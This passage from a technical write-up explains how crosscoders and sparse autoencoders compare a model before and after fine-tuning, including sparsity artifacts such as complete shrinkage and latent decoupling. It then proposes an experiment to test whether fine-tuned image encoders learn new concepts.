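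Latents can also change identity, for example if an unused latent takes on an unrelated concept. Batra and colleagues checked for this by matching the old and new dictionaries in full. The opposite error is also possible, since a dictionary that starts from the old concepts may combine them even when a new vector would describe the activations better.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for both models. Each latent has one activation fᵢ, computed from both models' activations for the same input, and two dictionary vectors, dᵢ for the original model and eᵢ for the fine-tuned one:

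x̂_old = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b_old

x̂_new = Σ fᵢ eᵢ + b_new

A concept that has only changed direction can keep the same latent, because dᵢ and eᵢ don't have to point the same way. To see whether a latent belongs to one model or both, researchers compare the lengths of its vectors using the relative decoder norm:

½ (1 + (‖eᵢ‖ − ‖dᵢ‖) / max(‖eᵢ‖, ‖dᵢ‖))

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classes a latent as specific to the original model if this value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to the fine-tuned model if it is at least 0.9. At 0.9 or above, dᵢ is at most a fifth as long as eᵢ, so a concept that fine-tuning made five times stronger would count as specific to the fine-tuned model even though it isn't new. If one model's activations are larger overall, all the values shift, so *Cross-Architecture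 Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes rescaling both models' activations before training.

Minder and colleagues found a more serious problem with crosscoders that use the sparsity penalty

λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖eᵢ‖)

This penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model in two ways. The first, complete shrinkage, occurs when the penalty reduces the concept's contribution in the other model to zero. Suppose a concept contributes 2.0 to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.15 to the original's, and λ is 0.4. The penalty shrinks 2.0 to 1.8 and 0.15 to zero, much as it shrank "water" in the earlier three-neuron example. The relative norm is then 1, as if the original model lacked the concept.

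The other is latent decoupling. If a concept contributes 1 to each model, a shared latent has a penalty of λ(1 + 1). Two separate latents, each with a zero vector for the other model, have the same total penalty, λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1). The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the separate ones look like one lost concept and one new one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

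To detect these errors, they take a latent that seems specific to the fine-tuned model and find the multiplier β that brings β fᵢ eᵢ closest to the original model's activations. They do the same for the fine-tuned model and divide the first β by the second. The ratio is near 0 if the original model lacks the concept and near 1 if both models have it equally.

The experiment compared a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, before and after chat training. The crosscoder with the sparsity penalty had 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat version, but most of them showed one of the two errors. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, largely avoided both errors, because it doesn't penalize vector length and because splitting a concept would use two of that fixed number of latents instead of one.

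BatchTopK can still miss small changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that after fine-tuning on a narrow task, the changed concepts are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction, so BatchTopK mostly selects shared latents. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that aren't shared, and add a loss that trains these latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations. BatchTopK could also miss the changes in an encoder fine-tuned to detect a small sign of disease.

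*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a simpler method, which trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the differences. This doesn't separate new concepts from existing ones that have become stronger. If "ladder" rises from 1 to 3 in one image, and a previously absent concept rises from 0 to 2 in another, both appear as a difference of 2.

Kassem and colleagues also add a latent's vector to the original model's activations. If the original model then shows the behaviour associated with fine-tuning, it already had the capability but rarely used it. For an image encoder, an engineer could add the vector in the same way and check whether the original model's later layers respond as the fine-tuned model's do.

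### The missing experiment on image encoders

Direct evidence about full fine-tuning of image encoders is thin. The crosscoder results above concern language models, and the vision studies each leave out part of the comparison:

| Study | Weights changed | Dictionary | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | No, only learned tokens | Mainly the original encoder's | Active patches, accuracy with few latents |
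| *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* | Yes, by fine-tuning | The original encoder's | FVU, overlap, CKA |
| Nakka | Yes, by fine-tuning | The fine-tuned encoder's | ROC-AUC, location and strength of activations |
| Järve and colleagues | Yes, by training from random weights | One per checkpoint and layer | Correlations between activations |

A better experiment would fine-tune all the weights of an encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2 on a task it does badly, such as classifying an unfamiliar kind of medical scan. Researchers would then train, say, five dictionaries on both the original and the fine-tuned encoder at several layers, using the same mixture of scans and ordinary photographs. A latent would be a candidate for a new concept if it appeared in all five dictionaries for the fine-tuned encoder and had no match in any dictionary for the original.

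Next, the researchers would train linear probes on every layer of the original encoder to predict each candidate's activations on new images. Candidates that the probes predict well would be new forms of information the original encoder already contained. The researchers would suppress each remaining candidate latent in the fine-tuned encoder and measure how much accuracy drops, then do the same with equally active old latents as a control. A second fine-tuning run with another seed would show whether the same concepts appear again.

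The experiment also needs a case where the answer is known. Kassem and colleagues tested their method on language models that had deliberately been given particular behaviours. For an image encoder, researchers could invent two symbols that linear probes on the original encoder can't tell apart, then fine-tune it to distinguish them. If the procedure didn't find a new latent for either symbol, its failure to find new concepts in medical scans would be weak evidence that there were none.
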